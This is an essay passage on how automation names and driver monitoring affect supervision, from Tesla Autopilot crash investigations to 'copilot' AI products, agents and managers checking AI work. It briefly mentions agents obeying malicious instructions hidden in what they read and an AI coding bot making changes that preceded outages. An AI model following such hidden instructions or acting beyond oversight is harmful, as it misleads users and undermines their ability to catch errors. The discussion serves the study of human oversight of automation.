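So far, the owner who waits for her car to react to a drifting van is hypothetical. For a name to contribute to her crash, it would have to give her a false belief, the belief would have to make her watch less or step in later, and this would have to happen when she needed to intervene. The naming studies support the first step fairly well but provide less evidence for the other two.

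### From belief to behaviour

Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, varied what drivers expected separately from what the car could do. They modified an Infiniti so that its steering system could run at high or low capability, then trained 96 drivers to expect one or the other. As a result, some drivers expected too much of the car, some too little, and the rest had it right. The drivers took the car on public roads in Virginia and then on a test track, where the researchers had them text or watch a video during some stretches. Midway through the track session, either the car began to leave its lane or a slow vehicle suddenly appeared ahead.

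On public roads, drivers trained to expect more from the car were more likely to have their hands off the wheel, whatever the car could actually do. They were also more likely to have their hands off just before the surprise, but the training had no effect on how quickly they responded to it. This is good evidence that expectations change how people behave while nothing is happening, but it doesn't show that expectations delay the response that prevents a crash. With only about 24 people per type of training for each event, the researchers could easily have missed a modest delay.

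Several drivers saw the slow vehicle but left the braking to the cruise control. They said afterwards that they wanted to "see what the car would do".

Beliefs did seem to affect the response in a simulator experiment on adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and distance but doesn't steer. For *The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies on Safety*, Gaspar, Carney and colleagues (2020) gave 231 people a short quiz and recruited from the top and bottom scorers. They widened the gap by teaching both groups how to work the controls but only the high scorers, in detail, what the system couldn't do. On a later test, the 39 people with weak mental models got 47 per cent of the questions about limitations right, against 92 per cent for the 39 with strong ones.

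All the drivers then met three hazards that the cruise control did not respond to: a slow motorcycle, a work zone, and a vehicle drifting towards the shoulder. Among drivers who switched the system off, those with weak models took longer to do so, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). They also got closer to the hazard (p = 0.04). Drivers with higher test scores tended to react faster, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4. There were only eight collisions, five in the weak group and three in the strong group, too few to support a conclusion.

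Gaspar and colleagues didn't assign people to the groups at random. In the strong group, 18 people had driven a car with adaptive cruise control before, compared with three in the weak group, so some of the difference between the groups may come from practice with the controls. Nearly everyone in both groups switched the system off for the work zone, so what a driver believes about the car probably matters less when the hazard is obvious.

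*Advanced vehicle technology*, a paper on 78 drivers in a similar simulator experiment, reports that those with more accurate mental models looked at the road ahead more often early in the drive. DeGuzman (2019), in *Driver Gaze Behaviour*, trained 16 people to recognise situations where a car's automation would predictably fail. In those situations, they changed how they monitored the car and took over sooner than they did for unpredictable failures. All 16 had the training, so the study can't show how untrained drivers would have done, but it suggests that knowing a system's limits is most useful when the driver can tell that one is approaching.

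### Looking at the obstacle and hitting it

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known experiment, which gave drivers very little time to see a hazard coming. The participants were 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on automated driving. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo that steered itself around a test track and kept its distance from a car in front, mostly at 70 km/h. After half an hour, the car in front swerved around an obstacle, either a full garbage bag or an inflatable car, about three seconds before the Volvo would reach it. The obstacle had also been briefly visible on a bend about ten seconds earlier.

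In the first of three experiments, 30 drivers heard only that the Volvo was designed to drive itself for the whole trip and that they should supervise it anyway. Eleven took their eyes off the road for more than eight seconds at a stretch, and one stared at the middle of the steering wheel for almost 40. One was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The car braked by itself in this experiment, and only one driver steered before it did.

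In the other two experiments, the car did nothing about the obstacle. The researchers tried to improve supervision with better instructions and with reminders on the dashboard.

| Drivers | Instructions | Reminders | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Two-page manual on the car's limits and the driver's duties | When they looked away too long | 5 (31%) |
| 30 | Half-hour class with videos, in most cases before the day of the test | When they looked away too long | 7 (23%) |
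| 30 | The same class | When they looked away too long or let go of the wheel | 9 (30%) |

Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28 per cent) hit the obstacle, and the differences between the rows could easily be due to chance. The class had explained that the car does not detect objects in the road and that the driver has to brake or steer around them. Of the nine drivers in the last row who crashed, seven had their hands on the wheel.

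Many of the drivers who crashed had expected the car to act. One recalled, "I thought that the car would brake or stop", and said that by the time he was going to brake, it was too late. Drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for the others. Victor and colleagues call this an expectation mismatch. The driver sees the obstacle but expects the car to deal with it, and discovers the mistake too late to respond. The researchers compare this to two badminton players who each leave the shuttlecock to the other.

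This explanation is plausible, but it has some weaknesses:

- The drivers rated their trust after the event, and someone who has just driven into a garbage bag may find "I trusted the car" the easiest thing to say.
- Some thought that hitting a target in a controlled test probably wouldn't be dangerous, and two of the five who hit the bag in the second experiment had decided not to intervene.
- In the third experiment, 38 per cent of those who crashed glanced away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 7 per cent of those who didn't crash, so attention still made a difference.
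- The researchers told everyone that the study was about "autonomous driving", which can't have helped the class to sink in.

Even so, inattention alone can't easily explain why someone holding the wheel and looking at the bag would drive into it. And people who know they are in an experiment should, if anything, be more alert than on the way to work.

The class's failure is the most interesting result for anyone who hopes to correct expectations by explanation. These drivers could presumably have passed a test on what the car doesn't detect, but their expectations in the moment were different and seem to have come from the half-hour of faultless driving they had just experienced. Seeing the car make an earlier mistake didn't reliably change those expectations either. In the second experiment, the car had drifted into the next lane halfway through the drive, and six of the 16 drivers didn't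 intervene. It eventually steered back by itself, which may have led those six to expect the car to correct its own mistakes.

A product name is a much weaker intervention than a half-hour class, so if experience can override the class this quickly, a modest name probably won't protect drivers for long. Victor and colleagues didn't vary the name, so this is a guess from their results.

A crash much like their test had already happened on a Californian motorway. In January 2018 a Tesla on Autopilot was following a large vehicle that changed lanes to avoid a fire truck parked across the lane. The Tesla accelerated and hit the fire truck at 31 mph. According to the driver's account in the NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, he had been drinking coffee and eating a bagel, with one hand resting on his knee and touching the wheel, and he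 noticed the vehicle ahead move over. Investigators blamed his inattention and overreliance on the automation, and a design that let him disengage from driving.

### Mountain View, March 2018

Two months later, a Tesla on Autopilot crashed in Mountain View, California, and the driver died. The case is unusually informative because the records show some of what he knew as well as what he did. This account follows the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020).

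The driver was a 38-year-old software engineer at Apple who had gotten the car about four months earlier. His wife said he knew he had to keep his hands on the wheel while using Autopilot and watched videos about the system in his spare time. On his way to work he passed a point where an exit lane splits off to the left. A widening wedge of pavement between the exit and the main road ends at a concrete barrier.

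In the previous month's data, the NTSB found that his car had steered towards that wedge twice before, on 27 February and 19 March. Both times his hands were on the wheel and he corrected the steering within two seconds. On 19 March he texted a friend that Autopilot "almost led me to hit the median again this morning".

On 23 March, Autopilot steered left into the wedge 5.9 seconds before impact, when the car was 560 feet from the barrier. The car detected no force from the driver's hands on the wheel. Two seconds later it lost track of the vehicle it had been following and began to speed up towards the 75 mph he had set. It gave no warning and did not brake, because its collision avoidance system was not designed to recognise that kind of object. The driver didn't brake or steer, and the car hit the barrier's crash cushion at 71 mph. An earlier crash had crushed the cushion, and the NTSB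 concluded that he would most likely have survived if the state had repaired it in time.

His phone had a strategy game open, and its data use in the last eleven minutes was typical of online play. The game had been active at some point during his commute on each of the four previous days, including the day of the text, and Autopilot was on each time. Investigators couldn't establish whether he was holding the phone when the car crashed.

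He plainly did not believe that Autopilot could handle this stretch of road. He knew its weakness there better than almost anyone, and he would have learned nothing new from a more modest product name. If he had a false belief, it was probably about his own ability to intervene. He had intervened in time at least twice and may have assumed that he would do so again, or he may just not have noticed where he was.

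The NTSB's probable cause combines Autopilot's steering error with the driver's lack of response. It attributes the lack of response to distraction, probably by the game, and to "overreliance" on the system. "Overreliance" can describe a driver who thinks the system is better than it is, or one who knows its faults and stops watching anyway. The evidence here fits the second description much better.

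### NHTSA's 956 crashes

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers a much larger sample of 956 crashes up to August 2023 in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of those crashes were fatal, killing 14 people.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. The hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes, and for at least ten in 19. Where investigators could reconstruct the driver's response, 82 per cent of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78 per cent steered that late or not at all. In one case, a car at highway speed hit a child getting off a school bus.

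This is strong evidence for the last part of the chain, since many of these crashes happened because the driver wasn't supervising. It is weaker evidence about what drivers believed. A driver who is reading his messages and one who is watching the truck but expects his car to stop will both brake late, and the vehicle's log looks the same. NHTSA says that the name "Autopilot" suggests that the driver isn't in control and may invite too much trust, and that other makers prefer words such as "assist" and "team". When it closed the case, it also described a "critical safety gap" between expectations and capabilities. Neither statement comes with evidence of what the drivers in these crashes thought.

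The sample also leaves out every driver who stepped in in time, so it can't show how often Autopilot users fail to supervise. NHTSA acknowledges that gaps in Tesla's data make even the crash rate uncertain.

A different group of crashes does point to a false belief. In 111 of the 956, the driver seems to have accidentally switched off the automatic steering by turning the wheel a little too hard, while the cruise control stayed on. The car kept its speed and drifted out of its lane. Investigators examined 55 of these crashes in detail, and in 43 the crash came within five seconds. Many of these drivers presumably thought the car was still steering. This is a mode error, much like the Asiana trainee's belief that his autothrottle was still controlling the speed. The drivers were wrong about the state of the car at that moment, and a better name for the system wouldn't have corrected that.

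NHTSA also criticised Autopilot for resisting drivers who tried to help steer, and for turning off its own steering if they persisted. The rival systems the agency tested let the driver steer for a moment and then resumed steering. Drivers who find that helping turns off Autopilot's steering have a reason to stop helping.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled every model with any version of Autopilot. It accepted that the controls might not be enough to prevent misuse, and changed the software to make warnings more effective and reduce mode confusion. In 2024, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into the recall, after 20 crashes in four months according to Bloomberg Tax's *Tesla Autopilot Probed by US After 20 Crashes in Four Months*. Tesla dropped the Autopilot name in North America in January 2026, which removed one possible source of false beliefs, but drivers still have to supervise its cars. As of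 August 2026, NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* still listed the lack of any performance standards for driver monitoring among its findings.

### A car that nearly always works

The Mountain View crash suggests a rival explanation for bad supervision that has little to do with false beliefs. People are bad at watching something that rarely needs them, as Bainbridge argued and the experiments on daydreaming pilots partly confirmed. Drivers will therefore become inattentive when a car drives well for weeks, whatever it is called and whatever they know about it.

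Victor and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 18 studies, none of them about cars, in which more automation improved routine performance but left people less aware of the situation and worse at recovering when something went wrong. In their own first experiment, serious inattention developed in less than half an hour. The NTSB cites research showing that drivers often stop attending to the road while automation is on, sometimes for long periods, and that consistent, reliable systems make users complacent.

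Owners' behaviour is harder to interpret. Gaspar and colleagues cite a survey in which some owners of cars with driver assistance were willing to do other things while driving, and take this as a sign that they misunderstood the technology. But owners who understand the system might say the same because they have found that it usually works. *Do you trust me?* reports that after a couple of hours on public roads, most drivers did not intervene when the car made a sudden manoeuvre around a hazard. The researchers inferred that the drivers trusted the car, but had not asked them. The car was already avoiding the hazard, so it was reasonable not to intervene.

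The two explanations overlap more than they first appear to. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake on one commute in a thousand. A driver who expects it to handle this morning's commute safely will be right 999 times out of 1,000, so that expectation is reasonable. The driver goes wrong by treating those odds as a reason to play a game while the car drives, when a single mistake could be fatal. An accurate description of the car can correct a driver who thinks it never fails, but it helps much less with one who knows the odds and is comfortable with them.

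The explanations predict different remedies. If false beliefs were the main problem, accurate instructions would be expected to prevent crashes. Such instructions had some effect on hand position in Russell's experiment and on following distance in Gaspar's, but no detectable effect on crashes in Victor's. Making drivers look at the road would be expected to prevent crashes if inattention were the whole problem, but more than a quarter of drivers in Victor's experiments still hit the obstacle. So both problems are probably real, and the most harmful beliefs seem to come from using the car.

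### Monitoring the driver

Carmakers can also have the car monitor its driver. In the older method, a sensor in the steering detects the slight turning force, or torque, of a hand on the wheel. In the Tesla that crashed at Mountain View, a light flashed on the instrument panel if the sensor had detected no torque for a while. A sound followed 15 seconds later and another 10 seconds after that. If the driver did not respond within five more seconds, the car slowed to a stop in its lane with its hazard lights on.

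On a motorway, behind another vehicle, the system allowed three minutes without hands on the wheel before the first warning, a flashing light. During the fatal trip it detected no hands for about a third of the time that Autopilot was on, yet gave no warning in the last 15 minutes. Tesla later shortened the intervals, but in early 2020 a driver at 90 mph still had ten seconds before a warning, enough to cover a quarter of a mile. European rules required a visual warning within 15 seconds.

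Shorter intervals would not solve the main problem, which is that a hand on the wheel is poor evidence of where the driver is looking. The man with the bagel was touching the wheel, and NHTSA found that drivers had crashed while meeting all of Tesla's requirements for driver engagement. The sensor can also fail to detect a hand that is on the wheel. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Tesla users complain that the car told them to hold the wheel when they already were.

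A camera comes closer to measuring the right thing. It films the driver's face, and software estimates where the driver is looking and how long their eyes have been off the road. Victor's reminders worked this way, although in the second experiment a researcher in the back seat, rather than software, watched the video and triggered the warnings. A glance away of more than 3.4 seconds brought up a message, and one of more than seven seconds also made the car slow gently.

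With the reminders, none of the 16 drivers looked away for longer than eight seconds, whereas more than a third did in the first experiment. The typical share of glances that lasted over two seconds fell from 11 to 7 per cent. These drivers also had fuller instructions and a different display, so the reminders may not explain all of the improvement. An earlier NHTSA study, which the NTSB describes, provides more direct evidence that reminders help. Drivers were more attentive when the prompt came after two seconds of disengagement than after seven.

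Monitoring drivers with a camera looks like a more promising way to keep their eyes on the road than a carefully chosen name or manual. The owner's manual of the Mountain View car contained more than 50 warnings about Autopilot's limits, and a message to keep hands on the wheel appeared every time the driver switched Autopilot on. He was apparently playing a game anyway. If he was looking down at his phone, a camera would have had a good chance of catching him.

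A camera that monitors drivers' gaze would not have flagged the Volvo drivers who were looking at the bag, because it can detect where people look but not what they expect the car to do. The car could warn drivers that it won't brake for an obstacle it has recognised and can't handle, but it can't warn them about one it hasn't detected, which is when they most need the warning.

de Winter, at Delft University of Technology, and colleagues investigated a design that swaps the roles, in a simulator experiment with 91 people. The human drives, an eye tracker watches the human, and the computer takes control only when the driver is distracted. The car doesn't announce whether this backup is active. The hope is that drivers will rely on it less if they can't tell when it is there.

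## What does calling software a copilot promise?

When software companies call a product a copilot, they promise roughly the arrangement in de Winter's simulator, where the human drove and the computer stood by to help. The common slogan "copilot, not autopilot" reassures buyers that the program will help while a person stays in charge.

### How the name spread

GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that hosts software projects, introduced GitHub Copilot in June 2021. The program suggested the next few lines of code as a programmer typed. GitHub described it as "your AI pair programmer". In pair programming, two programmers work at one computer, one typing and the other checking, and regularly swap roles. A captain and first officer exchange roles in a similar way, but Copilot left all the checking to the human.

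Microsoft extended the name to its office software in 2023 and then to much else. Thurrott's *Are You Not Entertained?*, a 2026 article on a site that follows Microsoft, puts the total at over 100 products and services. On 28 October, Microsoft (2026) announced that the "GitHub Copilot harness" was now the "Microsoft Copilot harness". A harness is the software around an AI model that lets it plan steps and use tools. Microsoft's customers use this one to build agents, which are programs that finish whole jobs. Five years earlier, the name referred to a program that finished a few lines of code.

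Microsoft's descriptions of the role vary too. Microsoft (2025) welcomed people to "your personal AI companion" in terms of use dated October 2025. Microsoft (2026) called it an "AI-powered assistant" in an August note on Copilot for individuals. Copilot users have to learn the role's duties product by product, whereas an airline pilot who hears "first officer" has a good idea of the duties even at an unfamiliar airline.

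### The case for the analogy

Sellen and Horvitz defend the word as a useful description of how AI should relate to its user. They work for the company that sells Copilot, although much of their article consists of warnings. In their account, "co-pilot" suggests a technological partner that:

- works under human direction and oversight;
- communicates fluently, in conversation;
- has some agency and motivation of its own in working towards shared goals;
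- can tackle a broad range of problems but also has a defined set of skills that add to the pilot's;
- backs up the pilot by helping to monitor the situation and taking over tasks when needed.

Sellen and Horvitz consider the pilot's ultimate responsibility the most important part of the analogy, and they conclude that designers should build a clear hierarchy with the human at the top. They concede that this won't always produce better results, since machines can be more accurate than people at some predictive and diagnostic tasks. A doctor who overrules a program's correct diagnosis would be using the authority a pilot has over a copilot, but her patient would be worse off. Sellen and Horvitz still want a human in charge, partly because it makes clear who is accountable.

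They also assume that the pilot understands the whole flight, while the copilot has a workable grasp of its part. This is often true of a programmer and her code, but much less so of someone who asks Copilot to explain a tax form he can't follow. An airline captain has to qualify for the job, whereas Microsoft's 2025 terms usually let people use Copilot from age 13.

Sellen and Horvitz then draw four lessons from aviation. Three are largely Bainbridge's points about monitoring, taking over and losing skill, and the fourth is that people trust automated output too readily. Sellen and Horvitz extend these lessons to office work. For example, someone who lets a program do most of a piece of research may gain only a shallow understanding of the subject, and so be less able to tell when the program is wrong.

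These lessons are sound, but almost all of them come from autopilots, so there would be less reason to expect them to apply if software really behaved like a copilot. The one lesson about human copilots comes from the Tenerife accident, which Sellen and Horvitz blame on too much deference to the captain. It fits awkwardly with a list that starts with human direction, because the KLM first officer was, if anything, too willing to accept direction. The list doesn't include objecting, though helping to monitor the situation comes close.

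They do suggest a role closer to a first officer's when they advise designers to consider having AI monitor people, rather than having people monitor AI. Spell checkers already do this, marking possible errors without taking over the writing.

Sellen and Horvitz loosened their advice on oversight between the 2023 preprint and the published version of their article. In the preprint, they wrote that users should control how and when they take part in the work. In the published version, they added that users should control the degree of oversight, and accepted that people may prefer automation without detailed oversight when the stakes are low and they understand the AI's behaviour well. This is sensible, but "copilot, not autopilot" no longer clearly describes a program that works without detailed oversight.

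### One accepted suggestion

Suppose a programmer at an online shop is writing the rule that decides whether a customer can still return an item. The shop allows returns for 30 days after delivery. She types a name for the rule, and her code assistant suggests a tidy line that counts 30 days from purchase. The line passes her test because the customer in her test order bought and received the item on the same day. She accepts the suggestion with one keystroke. A customer whose parcel takes 12 days to arrive now has only 18 days to return it.

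The assistant wrote the line of code and the programmer added it to the program, so they share the acting, but she does all the watching. She can delete the line, but the assistant can't stop her from releasing it. She and the shop will answer to the customer.

A real first officer holds his own qualification, tested by somebody other than the captain, and has trained in his airline's procedures. Nobody has tested the assistant on this shop's returns policy, and it may never have had access to that policy. The shop can fix part of this by giving the assistant the policy.

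A first officer also checks the captain. Suppose the programmer had typed the purchase date by mistake herself. An assistant designed only to continue her code would probably have built on the error. A separate program that reviews every finished change could well catch it, if it had the policy to compare with the code. Such programs exist, and they come closer to the role of pilot monitoring than the original Copilot did. But if the same AI model both writes and reviews the code, it may misread the policy in the same way both times.

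Unlike a first officer, who has both a duty to object and the power to take over, the review program can object only as forcefully as the shop allows. The shop could block any release until the programmer has answered the program's objection. This would give the program real standing, but it would somewhat undermine the idea that the program is subservient.

A copilot can land the aircraft alone, and this is where the analogy has improved most. The 2021 product could not take over a programmer's whole task, but current agents often can. They still don't share the danger. A first officer will be on board if the fuel runs out, so the captain has good reason to think he means it when he says they have enough. The assistant loses nothing if the returns rule is wrong, so its user doesn't have the same reason to trust its assurances.

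The programmer also sees the suggestion before she has asked herself which date counts, so she may never ask. Sellen and Horvitz point to research showing that people's judgement can depend on whether they see an AI's recommendation before or after making their own assessment. The programmer could guard against this by writing down what the rule should do with a late parcel before she sees the suggestion. The airline crews who best avoided mode confusion did something similar by working out what a selection would do before making it.

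### Doing the task for users or with them

Programs called copilots also differ in how much of the work they leave to the user. Khurana, Su and colleagues (2025) built two copilots for *Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me* and had 20 people use both in the spreadsheet program Google Sheets and in Figma, a design program none of them had used before. Typical tasks were charting the sales of the top five products across regions and designing a web page with a login section.

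AutoCopilot tried to carry out the user's whole request. GuidedCopilot gave step-by-step instructions with pictures of the buttons to press, and offered to automate only the trivial or repetitive steps. Users could correct the details it had extracted from their request before it automated any steps.

| | AutoCopilot | GuidedCopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the Sheets tasks completed | 35% | 88.5% |
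| Accuracy of the completed part, Sheets | 12% | 82% |
| Share of the Figma tasks completed | 20% | 55% |
| Accuracy of the completed part, Figma | 5% | 40% |
| Trial-and-error attempts, all participants | 192 | 89 |

Eighteen of the 20 participants felt more in control with GuidedCopilot in Sheets, and 16 did in Figma. One participant complained that AutoCopilot seemed to have "a mind of its own". About three-quarters of the trial-and-error attempts with AutoCopilot involved undoing something it had done wrong, and six people gave up on it entirely. Six participants, mostly men working in computer science, preferred AutoCopilot because they thought it saved time. One of them didn't want to learn how to make shapes in Figma and just wanted the work done.

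The experiment is weak evidence about good automation, because AutoCopilot worked poorly. Khurana and colleagues built it with GPT-4 and a limited set of functions, and instructed it to attempt full automation every time. When a request combined several operations, it could pick the wrong one or apply it to the wrong cells. For example, it might colour the entire sheet when asked to colour only the quantities above 40 in one column. A current agent would presumably do much better, and more users might then agree with the man who just wanted the work done.

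The finding about control is more likely to last. With GuidedCopilot, people could see each step and stop at a wrong one, but with AutoCopilot they saw a finished result and had to work backwards from it, much as a pilot does after missing a change in the autopilot's mode. Khurana and colleagues call both programs copilots, so a user could not have known from the name which kind of supervision to expect.

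### The digital copilot in medicine

Ong, Merle and colleagues make the same argument for hospitals in *Flight rules for clinical AI* (2026). Three of the ten authors work in Lufthansa's flight safety department, and the rest in ophthalmology. They want doctors to think of AI as a "digital copilot" that supports them, not as an autopilot that replaces their input. The doctor remains the "pilot-in-command" and accountable for the overall judgement. But they add that accountability can't rest with doctors alone, and that developers, safety engineers and healthcare organisations share in keeping the system safe. This is closer to real aviation than an analogy with only a pilot and a copilot, since an airline captain shares some duties with a dispatcher and works within procedures the airline wrote.

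Their main worry is lost skill. They cite an observational study of doctors who regularly used AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. When these doctors worked without the AI, their detection rate was 6 percentage points lower than before they started using it. Other changes over the same period may explain some of the drop.

Ong and colleagues make five proposals:

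- Hospitals should measure how well doctors perform without AI, and consider a minimum amount of unaided practice.
- Trainees should learn to reason independently before they get access to AI.
- Medical schools and professional bodies should agree on what every doctor who uses AI needs to know about it.
- Doctors should train in simulations where the AI fails, and hospitals that use it routinely could sometimes withdraw it without warning.
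- Doctors should understand a system well enough to know when to stop using it.

The first proposal addresses a problem that hospitals might not notice. If a radiologist agrees with the AI on 98 per cent of scans, either both are very good or the radiologist has stopped looking, and the hospital can't tell which from that figure alone. Having the radiologist regularly read a batch of scans without AI would help to distinguish the two cases.

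The last proposal is harder to carry out than its aviation equivalent. Automatic landing systems have stated limits, such as a maximum crosswind, beyond which pilots may not use them. A doctor using a general language model has no comparable list of limits, and the model may give a wrong answer as confidently as a right one. Ong and colleagues leave open whether engineers can build generative AI that keeps within clear boundaries and communicates its uncertainty.

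All five proposals look worthwhile, but none requires the digital copilot to question the doctor. They aim to prepare a human to supervise a machine and to manage without it, and a hospital would need them just as much if it called the system an autopilot.

### "For entertainment purposes only"

Microsoft's consumer terms for Copilot promised far less than the name suggests. The version that took effect on 24 October 2025 described Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only", told users not to rely on it for important advice, and said they used it at their own risk. Users were "solely responsible" for "Actions", sets of tasks that Copilot carries out at their request, and for any consequences. They also agreed to cover Microsoft's losses from claims arising from their use of Copilot.

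These terms did not apply to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the office version, unless Microsoft stated that they did for a particular app or service. So Microsoft was not generally telling companies that pay for its office software that the product was unfit for serious use.

Users noticed the wording in spring 2026, and it caused some amusement. Futurism quotes a Microsoft spokesperson who called it "legacy language" from Copilot's origins as a search companion in Bing. The spokesperson said it no longer reflected how people used Copilot and that Microsoft would change it in the next update. That may explain how the phrase got in, but it doesn't fully explain why it stayed, because Microsoft, by its own summary, rewrote and reorganised the terms in October 2025, when it also added the section on Actions.

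Microsoft has since revised its general services agreement for consumers, effective 30 September 2026. Microsoft's *Updates*, a summary of the most notable changes, lists a new name for the Copilot section and a clarification of which versions of Copilot the agreement covers. It lists no change to who is responsible for what Copilot does. Copilot's own terms of use are a separate document, so the summary does not show whether the entertainment clause has been removed.

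The August note for individuals is a better guide to how Microsoft now presents the product. Microsoft no longer mentions entertainment and offers Copilot as a way to get from an idea to "finished work". It encourages users to review all content before they act on it, so they still have to do the checking.

Disclaimers like these are normal in the industry. Jacobs notes in *Microsoft's AI in its own terms* that Elon Musk's xAI also warns users about false and offensive output. Making the user responsible fits the copilot analogy up to a point, because the pilot in command answers for the flight. But US regulations make the pilot in command "directly" responsible, and Sellen and Horvitz give the pilot "ultimate" responsibility. Both wordings leave room for others to answer for their own part, as a first officer does for his flying, while a clause that makes the user "solely" responsible does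 not.

The advice not to rely on Copilot for anything important conflicts more fundamentally with the name. A captain relies on the first officer all the time as a backup, to hear a radio call the captain missed or to land the plane if the captain collapses.

### Agents that work alone

In its August note, Microsoft says users describe what they need and Copilot Cowork does the work. It can create documents, draft and send email, schedule meetings and manage files. The user approves "sensitive actions" before they happen. Microsoft warns that agents can misinterpret instructions or follow malicious ones hidden in what they read. It tells users to monitor results closely but gives no figures on how many do.

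A person who approves an agent's work at the end of a long task can miss an error made at the beginning. Suppose a sales manager asks an agent to send clients the new price list. The agent finds two files with similar names, picks the older one, and spends an hour writing a message to each client. Then it asks permission to send. The manager reads a few messages, finds them polite and accurate, and approves. The agent asked before the sensitive action, but the mistake was in the choice of file, which did not look sensitive. Norman's objection to alarms applies here too, since the agent asks only about the kinds of action its designers thought risky.

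The four role questions show how far such an agent has moved from the original product.

| | First officer flying a leg | Assistant that suggests code | Agent that works for hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | The first officer | The programmer, with the assistant's suggestions | The agent |
| Who watches? | The captain, throughout | The programmer, suggestion by suggestion | The user, at approvals and at the end |
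| Who can overrule whom? | The captain has final authority, but the first officer can take over if the captain doesn't respond | The programmer can reject any suggestion | The user can refuse approval or stop the agent |
| Who answers for the result? | The captain for the flight, the first officer for his or her flying | The programmer and her employer | The user or the user's employer |

An agent is more like a real first officer than the 2021 Copilot was, because it can complete a whole task, as a first officer can fly a whole leg. But its user is less like a captain. When the first officer flies, the captain sits in the next seat with the same instruments and can take the controls within seconds. A user who starts an agent and goes to lunch is more like a pilot who sleeps while the other flies alone, an arrangement called single-pilot cruise that European regulators declined to accept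 in 2025.

Close supervision matters less if the user can undo the work. A bad draft wastes a few minutes, and reading it once at the end may be enough supervision, but an email to 200 clients can't be unsent. So it makes sense for users to decide how closely to watch an agent based on what it is able to do, which they can't learn from the word "copilot".

Some employers have already found that a programmer working with an AI still needs another human as the second qualified pilot. Jacobs reports at least two outages at Amazon's cloud business in which engineers let an AI coding bot make changes without sufficient oversight. Amazon attributed them to user error. After major outages in 2026, reportedly caused by faulty AI-generated code, Amazon's managers told staff that more senior engineers would have to approve any AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, according to Futurism.

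The senior engineer then also has a supervision problem. If he has ten hours a week for reviews and his colleagues produce 20 changes, he can spend half an hour on each. If agents help them produce 100, he has six minutes for each, and he may be reviewing code that none of them wrote. Khurana and colleagues cite research in which programmers often found AI-generated code harder to understand than their own, even after spending time on it.

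Companies that run agents can count how often users approve, reject or interrupt the agents' actions, but those counts would be hard to interpret. If two of an agent's 100 actions are wrong, a user who approves everything without reading has an approval rate of 100 per cent, while one who reads everything and catches both errors has 98 per cent. Interruptions are ambiguous too, because the user may be attentive or the agent may keep making mistakes.

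Planting known errors and seeing who catches them would be more informative. Ong and colleagues propose similar simulations for doctors, and United Airlines' simulator study of silent captains worked this way. Counting how often first officers spoke up on ordinary flights could not have shown the airline how slowly its crews reacted.

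## Do people check an AI less when it is called an employee or a teammate?

In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave managers identical documents with planted errors, described as drafted by an AI tool, an AI employee or a human employee. Across all the managers, calling the AI an employee rather than a tool made no statistically significant difference to any of the main outcomes, including how well they found the errors. The label seemed to matter only to managers whose firms already list AI agents on their organisation charts, but for them the effect was fairly large.

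Wiles and colleagues use "AI employee" to mean an AI agent with a standing role in a firm, including defined tasks, access to data and perhaps some authority to act. The underlying technology is often the same as in an agent that a person runs as a tool. Their example is Heath Ledger, an imaginary finance-department program with a job title and monthly performance reviews. It matches invoices to purchase orders, recommends which invoices to pay and can schedule routine ones for payment, but a human manager must sign off before any money leaves the firm.

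Of the 1,261 managers in human resources and finance whom Wiles and colleagues surveyed, 23 per cent said their organisation lists AI agents on organisation or workflow charts, and 31 per cent said its leaders present AI as an employee or teammate. Fortune (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 76 per cent of executives viewed agentic AI more as a coworker than as a tool. That survey measured opinions, so it doesn't show how carefully anyone checks an agent's work.

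### The experiment

Wiles is at Boston University, and her co-authors work for the research institute of the consulting firm BCG. They invited all 1,261 managers back for the experiment; 857 took part, and 813 of those passed an attention check. Each manager had 20 minutes to mark errors in up to five documents. HR managers reviewed job descriptions, and finance managers reviewed budgets.

Each label came with a short story about who had drafted the documents. The tool group read that they had drafted the documents themselves with an AI tool they had recently started using. The AI employee group read that the drafter was "ALEX-3, your AI employee", which had joined the team six months earlier as a direct report and appeared on the department's organisation chart. The third group read that the drafter was a human called Alex, who had also joined six months earlier and had the same place on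 the chart.

The experiment therefore varied how long the AI had been in use as well as its title. A manager might sensibly check the output of a new tool more closely than the work of a person or AI that has been on the team for six months. To isolate the effect of the title, Wiles and colleagues would have needed a fourth group whose AI tool had also been in use for six months.

Their main measure of accuracy, called F1, combines the share of the planted errors that a manager caught (recall, R) with the share of the manager's flags that marked real errors (precision, P):

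F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the documents contain ten errors and a manager flags five passages, four of them correctly. Recall is 0.4, precision is 0.8 and F1 is about 0.53. A manager can't get a high F1 by flagging everything or by flagging only the most obvious error.

The table gives the average for the tool group and, for the AI employee group, that average plus the estimated effect of the label.

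| | All managers: AI tool | All managers: AI employee | AI on the firm's chart: AI tool | AI on the firm's chart: AI employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (F1) | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Share of errors caught | 41% | 41% | 37% | 30% |
| Asked for another review when it could cost them | 46% | 48% | 50% | 72% |
| Responsibility assigned to themselves | 59% | 58% | 51% | 42% |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI | 14% | 17% | 19% | 27% |

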